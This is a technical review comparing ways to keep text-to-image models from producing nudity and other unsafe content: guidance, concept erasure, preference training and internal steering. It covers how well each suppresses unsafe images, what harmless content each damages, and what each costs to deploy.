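AlignGuard suppressed more nudity than UCE and ESD-u on both DreamShaper and SD-Turbo, although those two methods beat it on narrow, named concepts of this kind in the tests by Ruan and colleagues. ESD-u came close to AlignGuard on SD-Turbo but badly damaged that model's harmless pictures. FADE, a newer erasure method, suppressed the most nudity on DreamShaper but did less well on SD-Turbo.

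The missing guidance may account for some of the change, because ESD trains only a small push away from nudity into the model and relies on ordinary guidance to multiply it. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) reports a related result for EraseAnything, an erasure method for newer models. Training the erasure without guidance, instead of at the method's default guidance scale, raised the rate of nudity by roughly 60% to 70% on both models tested.

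CePU is the October 2026 study's own method. Ordinary preference training relies on errors in the predicted noise, which the researchers argue are a poor guide for models that jump almost directly to a finished picture. CePU compares the finished pictures that the model predicts from two neighbouring noise levels, and rewards the model when these agree for safe images and disagree for unsafe ones. In the study's nudity results, all the preference methods in the table removed at least 89% of the exposed body parts, even though the study describes the older ones as ineffective on fast models. AlignGuard was within three percentage points of CePU on both models.

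## What harmless content is damaged

Suppressing unsafe content can damage harmless content in four ways. Suppose developers train a model not to draw nudity. It may get worse at drawing unrelated subjects, such as teapots. It may also have trouble with closely related subjects, such as swimmers. When a prompt asks for a nude woman in a forest, the model may replace the woman or the forest instead of only adding clothes. It may also refuse a legitimate request, such as one for a Renaissance nude.

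### Unrelated pictures

ESD appeared to do almost no harm on COCO captions. After Gandikota and colleagues erased "nudity" at strength 1, the CLIP score fell from 0.1592 to 0.1585. FID improved from 14.50 to 13.68, possibly because COCO's photographs contain no nudity.

Gandikota and colleagues got a less favourable result when they tested the edited models on objects. They had the models generate pictures of ten kinds of object, including golf balls and parachutes, and used an image classifier to check whether each picture showed the requested object.

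| Strength | Reduction in nudity | Loss of accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising the strength from 3 to 10 removed little more nudity but more than doubled the damage to objects.

Erasing one object also damaged the others. Across the ten models, each with one of these objects erased, average accuracy on the other nine fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing the French horn did the most damage (75.8% to 49.4%), and erasing the church did the least (78.7% to 71.6%). The French horn was also the most thoroughly erased object, and the church the least. The ten objects have little in common, so the damage spread well beyond similar objects.

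AlignGuard's developers compared all three families on COCO captions, using Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Method | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| SLD-Medium | 71.45 | 32.24 |
| ESD-u | 72.98 | 29.61 |
| UCE | 72.01 | 32.01 |
| AlignGuard | 70.96 | 32.32 |

AlignGuard did the least damage on both measures, though SLD and UCE came close on CLIPScore. ESD-u's CLIPScore fell over three times as much as AlignGuard's and much more than in its developers' own test, possibly because Liu and colleagues had it erase seven broad words, such as "hate", instead of only "nudity". AlignGuard's FID rose more on the larger SDXL model, from 68.90 to 75.20.

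Preference training doesn't always protect harmless pictures this well. DUO's developers found in early experiments that the penalty for moving away from the reference model was not enough, so they added a term to preserve the model's predictions for pure noise. Even so, when Liu and colleagues trained DUO against violence, FID rose to 76.87. The DUO model they trained against nudity kept an FID of 69.96 but suppressed very little nudity.

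### Two verdicts on AlignGuard

Liu and colleagues' 23 volunteers also judged how well pictures matched 35 harmless COCO captions, and rated AlignGuard's pictures slightly higher than the original model's. Ruan and colleagues, who developed T2I-SPO, reached the opposite conclusion using harmless prompts from Pick-a-Pic. They used several automatic scores, including one for visual appeal alone and ImageReward, which estimates human preferences.

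| Model | ImageReward | CLIPScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.161 | 27.5 | 5.43 |
| RECE | 0.071 | 26.2 | 5.36 |
| AlignGuard | −0.106 | 25.9 | 5.47 |
| T2I-SPO | 0.282 | 27.0 | 5.47 |

ImageReward ranked the four models in the same order on two other sets of harmless prompts.

Both results can be true because they measure different things. In the table, AlignGuard's pictures look slightly better than the original model's but match their prompts less well. AlignGuard's CLIPScore also fell in its developers' own test, so both teams' automatic measures show some loss of prompt-following. Liu and colleagues suggest that the volunteers preferred AlignGuard because preference training on safe images tends to add visually pleasing effects. The volunteers also judged pictures of simple everyday scenes, where a missing detail is easy to overlook. People who write long,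 detailed prompts are more likely to notice the loss.

T2I-SPO has a higher ImageReward score than the original model, but its approach to safety may have little to do with this. Its training data also includes harmless Pick-a-Pic pairs that differ in quality, and ImageReward rose too when Fu and colleagues trained the original model on Pick-a-Pic with ordinary DPO and no safety data. T2I-SPO's CLIPScore was lower than the original model's.

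### Concepts close to the removed one

COCO scores can miss damage to concepts that are similar in shape or context to the erased one. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) points out that this is because most things in COCO are only weakly related to whatever a method erases. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), for example, erasing "cup" reduced accuracy on "wine glass" from over 90% to under 50% in every edited model.

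Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, measured how far such damage spreads. They chose 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased one concept at a time, generated 500 images of each of the others and counted how many a classifier still recognized. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, greatly reduced recognition of other dogs but had almost no effect on vehicles or buildings. The exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote (a small shelter for church bells), which got worse whichever concept the researchers erased. The original model had drawn these two correctly only about 60% of the time, so the concepts that a model draws least reliably before erasure seem to be the most easily damaged.

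This pattern is more local than the damage Gandikota and colleagues found with ESD-u. Bui and colleagues tested more leniently, counting a picture as correct if the right answer was among the classifier's top five guesses, whereas Gandikota and colleagues accepted only the top guess.

Bui and colleagues also erased "nudity" and "gun" and found little effect on the 25 concepts. This is weak evidence that the edits leave harmless content undamaged, because none of the 25 is a person, a piece of clothing or a weapon.

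*Erasing More Than Intended?* introduced EraseBench, a benchmark that tests whether erasing one concept damages similar ones. The researchers erased a concept such as "cat" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then asked the model for similar things, such as tigers and cheetahs. They used CLIP to check whether the pictures showed what the prompt named.

| Method | Erased object still recognized | Similar objects recognized | Similar artists' styles recognized |
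|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% |

(Receler and AdvUnlearn are erasure methods that train against adversarial prompts.)

UCE protected similar objects best but left far more of the erased object than the other methods did. Stronger erasure doesn't always do more damage to similar objects. Receler left a third as much of the erased object as ESD did, with almost the same damage. With artists' styles, Receler did much more damage.

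Concept erasure can also make a picture look worse even when it shows the right thing. Eleven people compared pictures of non-erased concepts from the original model and from UCE, and preferred the original model's pictures for their overall quality and fewer distortions.

### Guidance and erasure on the same neighbours

The most informative comparison between families comes from Moon, Lee and colleagues' *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024). For each concept they removed from Stable Diffusion 1.5, they selected the 100 dictionary words that CLIP rated closest to it. They then asked for "a photo of" each word and measured how often the images showed what the word names. The table gives their averages for three kinds of unsafe content.

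| Method | Unsafe prompts that still gave unsafe images | Neighbouring concepts drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.7% | 60.9% |
| SLD | 33.9% | 54.1% |
| ESD | 34.3% | 12.4% |
| UCE | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| MACE | 34.4% | 13.3% |
| Receler | 27.2% | 32.7% |

SLD and ESD suppressed almost the same amount of unsafe content, but SLD kept most of the neighbouring concepts and ESD lost most of them. UCE also kept most of the neighbouring concepts, but it suppressed hardly any unsafe content.

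Some of ESD's loss probably came from general damage to the model. On ordinary COCO captions, ESD's ImageReward score fell from 0.172 to −0.284, MACE's fell to −1.403, and SLD's fell only to 0.107.

Erasing one concept can also damage others that seem unrelated. After the researchers erased the yellow cartoon character Pikachu, the share of correct banana pictures fell from 80% to 50% with SLD, 40% with MACE and 20% with ESD. In the example pictures, MACE still drew a banana but in the wrong colour, perhaps because erasing Pikachu also removed some of the model's ability to draw yellow.

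Erasure sometimes protects neighbouring concepts better than guidance does. In a study by ESD's developers, 13 people judged whether generated pictures could be an artist's real work. When a different artist's style had been removed, pictures from ESD-x looked more genuine than those from SLD or a negative prompt. Moon and colleagues found the reverse for artists' styles: SLD preserved 56.3% of neighbouring concepts and ESD preserved 38.4%. The ESD developers' study covered only five artists and used the version of ESD that interferes least with other styles.

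No study appears to have tested all three families on harmless concepts close to the removed one. Liu and colleagues compared all three, but only on unrelated COCO captions. Moon and colleagues tested neighbouring concepts but did not include preference training, and EraseBench covered only erasure. Preference training might do well on such a test, since its pairs show the model what to keep, but this is a guess. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) provides software that could help with this comparison. It runs twelve published methods through the same tests, including tests of concept retention, and lets other researchers add their own.

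### Protecting the neighbours

One possible remedy is to add neighbouring concepts to the list that an erasure method preserves. EraseBench tested this while erasing "cat". Adding "tiger" and "panther" improved pictures of those animals but didn't restore their original quality, and cats gradually reappeared. Adding unrelated concepts, such as "house" and "boat", didn't help.

Bui and colleagues instead looked for a better replacement for the erased concept. For each concept they erased, they tried seven replacements, and they found three patterns:

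- **A synonym** did almost no damage but failed to erase the concept.
- **An unrelated concept or an empty prompt** erased the concept but harmed its neighbours.
- **A close relative that isn't a synonym** did the least harm while still erasing the concept. For the English springer, this was another breed of spaniel.

Their method, AGE, finds such a replacement automatically. For an erased concept c_e and a possible replacement c_t, it solves

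$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{c_t}\;\Big[\lVert \epsilon_{\theta}(c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(c_t)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta}(c_t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(c_t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

where θ* are the original weights and θ the edited ones. The search for c_t makes both terms as large as possible. A large first term rules out synonyms, because a synonym's prediction would be close to that of the erased concept. A large second term picks out a concept that the edit disturbs, which is usually a near neighbour. Training then adjusts the weights to make both terms small, so the model draws the replacement when asked for the erased concept and still draws the replacement correctly.

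Bui and colleagues report that AGE preserves harmless concepts almost perfectly, but it did less well when Kim and colleagues compared methods for removing nudity in their study of PAIR. AGE left as much nudity as ESD did (8.00%) and had a worse FID on COCO captions (24.01, compared with 18.65 for ESD and 17.56 for the original model). A good replacement may be easier to find for a dog breed than for nudity.

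*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) changes the direction of the edit instead. The direction that represents a concept also contains features it shares with other concepts, so the paper's method, CARE, uses a small set of concepts that should be preserved and removes mainly what is specific to the target. This works best when the target has clearly distinct features. Otherwise, developers still have to choose between erasing more of the target and preserving more of the other concepts.

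### When guidance overlaps with a harmless prompt

Guidance can damage a picture because the unsafe text and a harmless prompt often overlap. For example, a prompt about sunbathing and a text about nudity both involve people and bare skin. If the program subtracts everything the unsafe text adds, it also subtracts part of what the user requested.

For example, let p = ε_p − ε_∅ be the change that the prompt makes to the denoiser's prediction, and u = ε_u − ε_∅ the change that the unsafe text makes. Suppose p is (1, 0) and u is (0.6, 0.8), so they overlap in the first component. The table compares three ways to subtract u, leaving out the guidance scale.

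| What the program subtracts | Result | Share of the prompt's effect left |
|---|---|---|
| All of u | (0.4, −0.8) | 40% |
| Only the part of u at right angles to p | (1, −0.8) | 100% |
| Just enough of u to reach a threshold | (0.94, −0.08) | 94% |

The second row is the approach of *Re-imagine the Negative Prompt Algorithm* (2023), which removes the shared part from u before subtracting, so the subtraction can't weaken the prompt. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) applies the same idea inside the attention layers of newer, transformer-based models. One of its examples removes an easel from a scene and leaves the rest in place.

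The third row follows Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, who criticize fixed guidance for distorting harmless details even when the unwanted content is absent. Their program first estimates how strongly that content is present:

$$\text{presence} = \lVert \epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon_p - \epsilon_u\rVert^2$$

The presence is high when the prompted prediction is far from the unprompted one and close to the unsafe one. In the example it is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Subtracting a tenth of u is the smallest correction that lowers it to a threshold of 0. If p and u were perpendicular, for instance with u at (0, 1), the presence would be −1 and the program would change nothing. In practice, the program also uses evidence from earlier steps and makes the correction somewhat stronger than the minimum.

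Preserving the overlap can weaken the defense against jailbreak prompts. If a jailbreak prompt makes the model predict almost the same noise as the unsafe text, p and u point in nearly the same direction. The part of u at right angles to p is then close to zero, so the second approach would subtract almost nothing. The third approach would still act, because the estimated presence would be high, but it would also act on a harmless prompt whose prediction was just as close to the unsafe one.

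### The rest of an unsafe scene

A prompt that contains something unsafe may also describe harmless things that the user has a legitimate reason to want. *Six-CD* (2024) measured how well models draw the harmless part of such prompts. All the methods it tested damaged this part more than they damaged images from entirely harmless prompts.

The results of Moon and colleagues are more encouraging. They listed what each prompt mentioned besides the removed concept and asked a vision-language model whether the picture contained those things. The original model drew 56% of them, and the edited models drew between 50% and 60%. Some did better than the original, perhaps because they no longer had to fit the removed character or celebrity into the scene. However, the researchers left unsafe content out of this test because it tends to affect the meaning of the whole prompt.

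This damage is hard to measure for nudity, because a model can score well on similarity to the original pictures by leaving the nudity in. In the PAIR study, an erasure method called SPM preserved the structure of the original pictures best, with a similarity score of 80.69 compared with 75.11 for PAIR. But SPM left nudity in 25% of the images, compared with 2.67% for PAIR. When the researchers corrupted all of PAIR's training pairs, its similarity score rose to 78.12, but it became worse at removing nudity.

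Ruan and colleagues compared all three families on unsafe prompts using PickScore, which estimates people's preferences.

| Method | I2P, sexual prompts | NSFW-56K, sexual prompts | I2P, all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 19.33 | 19.77 | 19.56 |
| SLD-Strong | 19.14 | 19.28 | 19.45 |
| ESD-u | 18.70 | 18.63 | 19.11 |
| UCE | 18.90 | 18.38 | 18.82 |
| RECE | 18.75 | 18.43 | 19.14 |
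| AlignGuard | 18.82 | 18.86 | 18.94 |
| T2I-SPO | 19.38 | 19.14 | 19.61 |

Among the methods that didn't use PickScore in training, SLD had the smallest drop in PickScore on every set. This may be partly because it blocks less unsafe content. PickScore is higher when a picture matches its prompt, so a model that still draws the unsafe content has an advantage, and more than a third of SLD's images for the explicit prompts were unsafe.

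In Ruan and colleagues' results, AlignGuard scored higher on quality than all three erasure methods on the explicit prompts and higher than UCE on the full I2P set. These scores don't consistently support their conclusion that AlignGuard loses more quality on unsafe prompts than concept erasure does.

Guidance can also ruin a scene if it is too strong. Kil and colleagues report that a high safety scale in EBSG can pull the whole picture towards the safe target, such as "clothed person", and lose details from the rest of the prompt. In other systems, colours may become oversaturated and bleed into one another before the picture becomes incoherent. *ASCG* (2026) notes that NudeNet labels such pictures as safe because it can't find a human figure in them. The paper's method therefore trains its own classifier to recognize this damage while the picture is forming.

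### Legitimate content that looks unsafe

*OVERT* (2025) collected 4,600 harmless prompts that sound harmful, in nine categories, and found that several leading image generators often refused them. The methods compared here usually make the generator draw something else instead of refusing, so users may not realize that a safety measure changed their picture.

When a classifier wrongly flags a harmless prompt, a small correction does less damage than a refusal. *CGCE* (2025) describes a method that adjusts prompts that a classifier flags as unsafe. The classifier wrongly flagged 2,154 COCO captions, but the adjustments were so small that the pictures kept their quality and still matched the captions.

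Knives are a harder case because Liu and colleagues want a model to draw a knife in a kitchen but not in a scene of harassment. Erasing the word "knife" would affect both pictures. A model could in principle learn the difference from pairs of images, if the safe image in each pair kept the knife and changed what someone was doing with it.

A model probably doesn't learn this distinction well from AlignGuard's training data. One unsafe caption for "knife" describes a cut throat. The safe captions leave out the harmful content, so many of the safe pictures probably contain no knife. The instructions for writing unsafe captions about guns give "A silver gun gleams on a darkened table" as a good example, although nobody in that scene is being hurt. A model could easily learn from such pairs to avoid weapons in general. Liu and colleagues don't report a test on harmless pictures of knives or guns.

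Giorgione's *Sleeping Venus* poses a different problem because nudity is part of a legitimate request. Context can distinguish a kitchen knife from an attack, but a faithful copy of this painting has to show a naked woman. Ruan and colleagues use the painting to illustrate how safety and fidelity can conflict. A model that learns only to avoid nudity may cover the goddess or produce a poor picture that ignores the request.

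T2I-SPO is supposed to ease this conflict by weighing quality against harm, but the published results suggest that it would also cover the nude goddess in the *Sleeping Venus*. On I2P's sexual prompts, its pictures showed only four exposed breasts, buttocks or genitals, fewer than those of any other method in the comparison. Its pictures may be more attractive than AlignGuard's, but they contain even less nudity. To draw the goddess faithfully, a model would need to treat nudity in a famous painting differently from nudity elsewhere, and Ruan and colleagues' scores for harmless prompts don't measure whether T2I-SPO can do that.

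## What each method costs to deploy

Guidance takes almost no work to set up, but it can slow the generation of every picture. Training takes hours or days, but a developer only does it once, and it adds no time to each picture afterward.

### Setting up

| Method | What the developer supplies | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt, SLD | A text | None |
| UCE | Names of concepts and their replacements | Less than a minute |
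| ESD | The name of a concept | 1,000 updates, one latent each |
| T2I-SPO | 10,760 image pairs with quality and harm scores | About 36 GPU-hours |
| AlignGuard, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 15,690 pairs of prompts and their images | About 14 GPU-hours |
| AlignGuard, SDXL | The same number of pairs | About 126 GPU-hours |

For each update, ESD partly denoises a picture to produce a latent. If it stops at a random point in a 50-step run, this takes 25 steps on average. The 1,000 updates then need about as much denoising as generating 500 finished pictures, plus the training itself.

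Liu and colleagues trained each AlignGuard LoRA on a single GPU, which took about 2 hours for Stable Diffusion and 18 for SDXL. The totals in the table cover all seven categories. The LoRAs don't depend on one another, so a developer with seven GPUs could train them all in the time one takes.

These figures don't include the time needed to generate AlignGuard's 31,380 training images. At two seconds each, that takes about 17 hours, longer than training takes on Stable Diffusion. A developer can reuse the prompts for another model but has to generate the images again.

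Ruan and colleagues trained T2I-SPO for about 6 hours on six GPUs. Their GPUs were a different type from AlignGuard's, so the comparison is only approximate. The 6 hours also exclude training the separate network that scores harm, which needed its own 90,000 pairs.

All three methods take far less compute than removing unsafe images from the training data and retraining the model from scratch. Even AlignGuard's 126 GPU-hours for SDXL are less than a thousandth of the 150,000 that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 took.

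### Cost per picture

The denoiser uses most of the compute needed to make a picture, so the number of predictions it makes is a good measure of the total.

| Method | Predictions per step | Predictions in 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 2 | 100 |
| Negative prompt | 2 | 100 |
| SLD | 3 | 150 |
| CASG with seven categories | 9 | 450 |
| ESD, UCE, AlignGuard or T2I-SPO | 2 | 100 |

Guided sampling usually makes two predictions at each step. A negative prompt adds no computation, while SLD adds a third prediction, which increases computation by half. CASG adds one prediction for each category.

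Liu and colleagues point out that AlignGuard doesn't change the model's architecture, so the trained model runs at the same speed and works with existing software.

Training therefore takes less computing time than guidance only if the model makes enough pictures. If denoising a picture takes 2 seconds with ordinary guidance, SLD adds 1 second. The added time would match AlignGuard's 14 hours of training after 50,400 pictures, or after about 113,000 if we include the 17 hours for drawing the training images. A busy service would soon make that many, but a person running the model at home might never do so.

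### Changing the rules

An operator may want different rules for different users. A child's account might need the strictest protection, while an artist might have good reason to draw nudes.

Guidance makes this easy. The program can use SLD-Max for the child and a weaker setting, or none, for the artist, using the same model. To cover a new kind of content, the operator edits the text. Each new text still needs testing, because Xiang and colleagues found that even replacing keywords with synonyms changed SLD's results considerably.

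UCE is the easiest weight-changing method to update. Gandikota and colleagues used one calculation to erase 100 artistic styles, reduce bias in pictures of 35 professions and moderate sexual content. If another artist asked to have their style removed, a developer could add the name and rerun the calculation. However, the edit applies to everyone who uses those weights, so different rules for different accounts require separate copies of the edited matrices.

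Preference training is the slowest method to adjust. T2I-SPO's balance between quality and harm depends on λ, which determines the winner of each training pair, so changing λ requires another training run. AlignGuard's balance depends partly on the weight in its loss, and Liu and colleagues had to train a model for each value. Raising the weight from 5,000 to 6,000 improved FID from 71.72 to 70.46 but increased IP on their own prompts from 0.16 to 0.21.

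An operator who keeps a LoRA separate from the model can switch it on for some accounts and off for others. If the operator switched off only AlignGuard's LoRA for sexual content on an artist's account and kept the other six, the artist would probably still get very few nudes, because the hate LoRA by itself reduced the IP of sexual prompts from 0.54 to 0.11.

### Models that a company hosts

When a company runs the model on its own servers, users can't edit the sampling program, so guidance is as hard for them to remove as a change to the weights.

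The company can also combine methods. For a hosted model, Liu and colleagues recommend using AlignGuard with a separate safeguard such as Latent Guard, which checks the encoded prompt against a list of forbidden concepts. An image filter can catch some of the unsafe pictures that are still produced. In the tests by Ruan and colleagues, Stable Diffusion's built-in filter reduced flagged images on I2P's sexual prompts by about two thirds. If a trained model still produced unsafe pictures for 10% of prompts and a filter caught two thirds of those, about 3% would get through. The true figure could be higher, because the unsafe pictures that a trained model still produces may also be the hardest for a filter to detect.

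Liu and colleagues report that commercial services rely heavily on filters, and that closed models often use lists of banned words, language models that check or rewrite prompts, and analysis of the finished images. Their sources include OpenAI's 2023 system card for DALL-E 3.

### Models that anyone can download

Gandikota and colleagues note that guidance offers little protection once the weights are public, because users can leave it out. A developer who wants the protection to apply by default has to put it into the weights.

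A LoRA published as a separate file has the same weakness, since users can decline to load it. Liu and colleagues therefore advise developers to proceed in this order:

1. Train the safety LoRAs before releasing the model.
2. Merge them into a single LoRA, ΔW.
3. Add it to the original weights W, giving W′ = W + ΔW.
4. Publish only W′.

For example, if an original weight is 0.80 and the LoRA changes it by −0.05, the developer publishes 0.75. Users can't tell from this number what the original was. If the developer also published the LoRA, users could add the 0.05 back.

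This advice works only if the model's original weights have never been public. Anyone can still download the unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.5, so a safer version protects only the people who choose it. Liu and colleagues say that undoing a merged LoRA would require retraining. Retraining may not be much of an obstacle, since a little harmless fine-tuning was enough to bring back content that other methods had erased.

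At least one major developer, Black Forest Labs, seems to have changed a model's weights before release. *OBLIVIATE* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's 2025 model, FLUX.2, as a frontier release that already reflects concept erasure, but doesn't specify which method the company used.

### Models that need only a few steps

Many newer models make a picture in 2 to 8 steps instead of 50 to 100. Developers create them by distillation, in which a fast model learns to reproduce the results of a slower one. These models often run without classifier-free guidance, which leaves a negative prompt with nothing to act on. With a guidance scale of 1, the negative-prompt formula becomes

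$$\epsilon_u + 1\cdot(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_u) = \epsilon_p$$

The unsafe prediction cancels out, and only the user's prompt affects the picture.

SLD doesn't cancel in the same way, because it subtracts a separate safety term. But it would need three predictions per step where the fast model needs one, which would triple the computation. Its timing would also have to change, because SLD-Medium starts after ten steps and so would never start in a four-step run.

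A developer could instead make the slow model safe and distill it again. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* cites one distillation method that takes 32 GPU-hours and another that takes 2,592 (36 hours on 72 GPUs). The protection also might not carry over to the fast model. The paper's own method, CePU, trains the fast model directly in about 15 minutes on one GPU.

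CePU changes what preference training measures. In an ordinary diffusion model, the error in the predicted noise and the error in the predicted picture are proportional:

$$\lVert z_0 - f_\theta(z_t)\rVert^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\rVert^2$$

Here z_0 is the clean latent, f_θ(z_t) is the model's prediction of it, and 1 − α_t is the proportion of noise. Ordinary preference training can therefore use the noise error to judge how well the model draws an image. Some fast models mix part of the noisy latent into f_θ, so the noise error is no longer proportional to the error in predicting z_0.

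CePU therefore uses the difference between the model's predictions at two neighbouring noise levels, t and t′:

$$C_\theta(x) = \lVert f_\theta(z_t) - f_\theta(z_{t'})\rVert^2$$

The method replaces the noise error E_θ in the DPO loss with C_θ. A second term keeps the trained model's predictions for safe prompts close to the original model's.

The new measure is an approximation because it leaves out the terms linking every pair of noise levels, which the program can't calculate from only two levels. The researchers describe it as a heuristic that they justify by testing.

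One test removed celebrities from DreamShaper-V8-LCM, a four-step model. A detector recognized Angelina Jolie in 61% of the original model's pictures of her and in none after CePU. Recognition of other celebrities fell from 68% to 55%. AlignGuard, UCE and ESD-u also removed Jolie completely, but recognition of the others fell further, to 33%, 26% and 2% respectively. On an earlier version of the model, the detector still recognized Jolie in 19% of pictures after CePU.

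Preference training normally needs a safe counterpart for each unsafe image, but an object such as a golf ball has no obvious one. For objects, the researchers therefore trained only on the images to avoid. Across ten objects, a classifier's recognition of the removed object fell from 64% to zero, while its recognition of the other objects fell from 62% to 61%. With ESD-u, a concept erasure method, recognition of the other objects fell to 37%.

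### Steering inside a flow transformer

FLUX.1 has 12 billion parameters, while the denoisers in early Stable Diffusion models generally had fewer than 1 billion, so fine-tuning FLUX.1 takes much more compute. Its two versions are FLUX.1-dev, which takes about 28 sampling steps, and FLUX.1 Schnell, which takes four and runs without guidance. Both are flow models, which predict a velocity instead of noise, and use a transformer as the denoiser.

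Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026), in *SHIFT*, steer this transformer from the inside. In its first 19 blocks, the network keeps the text and the image as separate sets of vectors that exchange information. SHIFT changes the text vectors as they leave each block. To prepare it, a developer runs the model on pairs of prompts such as "a girl on a beach" and "a girl on a beach, nudity". The average difference between the two sets of text vectors gives a direction v that represents nudity. During sampling, the program subtracts it from each text vector X:

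$$\tilde{X} = X - \alpha v, \qquad \alpha = \gamma\,\eta\,c$$

The operator chooses γ, the overall strength. The factor c measures how similar the prompt is to the word "nudity", and the program keeps it between 0 and 0.15. The factor η comes from a small classifier that estimates the probability that the concept is still present in the text vectors. At 50%, η is about 1, so with γ at 225 and c at 0.04, α is about 225 × 0.04 × 1 = 9. If the prompt has no similarity to the concept, c is 0 and this correction has no effect. SHIFT also makes a smaller correction to a vector that summarizes the whole prompt.

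The table shows results for nudity on FLUX.1 Schnell. The body parts again include feet, bellies and armpits.

| Method | Body parts on I2P | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 612 | 31.63 | 31.59 |
| EraseAnything | 408 | 32.89 | 31.35 |
| UCE | 364 | 31.65 | 31.55 |
| SHIFT, γ = 225 | 124 | 31.80 | 31.51 |
| SHIFT, γ = 250 | 105 | 31.91 | 31.50 |
| SHIFT without c, γ = 35 | 52 | 32.50 | 30.84 |

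SHIFT left less than a third as many exposed body parts as UCE and had little effect on harmless pictures. Its advantage was much smaller on FLUX.1-dev, where 152 exposed body parts remained with SHIFT and 173 with UCE. Directions calculated on Schnell left almost as few on dev (156), so an operator who runs both versions may need to prepare only one set of directions.

Preparing a direction from 135 pairs of prompts took about 16 minutes on one GPU, compared with 48 minutes to train EraseAnything. About half of that preparation time went into fitting the classifiers. Each concept needs 243 MB of storage. Seven concepts would need about two hours of preparation and 1.7 GB. The correction uses the prediction the model already makes, so it should add much less computation per picture than SLD's third prediction.

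Konovalova and colleagues also steered away from all seven I2P categories together. On Schnell, the share of flagged images fell from 41% to 14%, compared with 34% for EraseAnything. SLD had trouble with this task because some of its categories pushed in nearly opposite directions. In SHIFT, the directions for the harmful categories are very similar, with an average cosine of 0.89, so they reinforce one another. This similarity may be partly because the researchers used the same 135 base prompts for every category. Prompt-following declined more on FLUX.1-dev, where CLIPScore fell from 30.91 to 28.58.

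SHIFT leaves the unwanted concept in the model's weights, so Konovalova and colleagues intend it for hosted models. They tested prompts that describe a concept without naming it, but not jailbreak prompts designed to defeat SHIFT.

### Models that draw one piece at a time

Autoregressive image generators work like language models. They divide a picture into a grid of small pieces, called visual tokens, and predict them one at a time, usually from the top left to the bottom right. Liquid, for example, uses 1,024 tokens per picture. At each position, the model scores every possible token, and the program uses the scores to choose one.

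Negative prompts transfer easily to autoregressive models, because these models can apply classifier-free guidance to their token scores. SLD needs more changes. Its warm-up would leave the top of the picture unprotected, because the model draws that part first. Momentum doesn't work either, since the model predicts each token only once. Shakibania and colleagues adapted SLD by removing both features.

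Their own method, Obliviate, transfers ESD's idea to these models. A frozen copy of the original model draws a complete unsafe picture. At each position k, the target scores are

$$\ell_{\text{target}} = \ell^*(x_{<k}, \varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\ell^*(x_{<k}, c) - \ell^*(x_{<k}, \varnothing)\big]$$

where ℓ* gives the frozen model's scores, x_{<k} is the part of the picture drawn so far, c is the unsafe prompt and ∅ is the empty one. Both predictions continue the same partial picture. If they continued different ones, such as a beach and a car, the scores would differ for reasons that had nothing to do with the unsafe content. In an early experiment with separate pictures, the model lost its ability to draw before it forgot the concept.

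The target scores give a probability for every token, and training moves the edited model's probabilities closer to them at all positions at once. Training only on the most likely token gave similar suppression on Liquid but a much worse FID (23.24 compared with 15.41).

The table gives the share of pictures with nudity for two of the three models tested.

| Method | Liquid, I2P | Liquid, Ring-A-Bell | Janus-Pro, I2P | Janus-Pro, Ring-A-Bell |
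|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 17.8% | 91.6% | 14.4% | 55.8% |
| Negative prompt | 7.7% | 35.8% | 10.7% | 19.0% |
| Adapted SLD | 6.7% | 59.0% | 20.3% | 22.1% |
| Obliviate | 5.3% | 3.2% | 5.2% | 1.1% |

On Liquid, Obliviate was only slightly better than the two guidance methods, which need no training, on ordinary prompts, but its advantage was much larger on jailbreak prompts. The adapted SLD increased nudity on I2P for Janus-Pro, so an operator can't assume that a method designed for diffusion models will help on another architecture.

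Training took 1,000 steps for Liquid, 400 for Janus-Pro and 30 for Emu3-Gen. The best wording for the erased concept depended on the concept. A detailed description worked better for nudity, but the short phrase "Coca-Cola logo" worked far better than a description of the logo's white lettering. On Emu3-Gen, the logo remained in 4% of pictures with the short phrase and 91% with the description.

Obliviate was less effective against gore, which remained in 39% of Liquid's pictures and 78% of Janus-Pro's on prompts for bloody content. It also became less effective as more objects were erased from one model. Shakibania and colleagues merged LoRAs for different objects on Janus-Pro. When they erased one or two objects, those objects disappeared completely. With three, the erased objects still appeared in 12% of pictures on average, and with five, in 48%.
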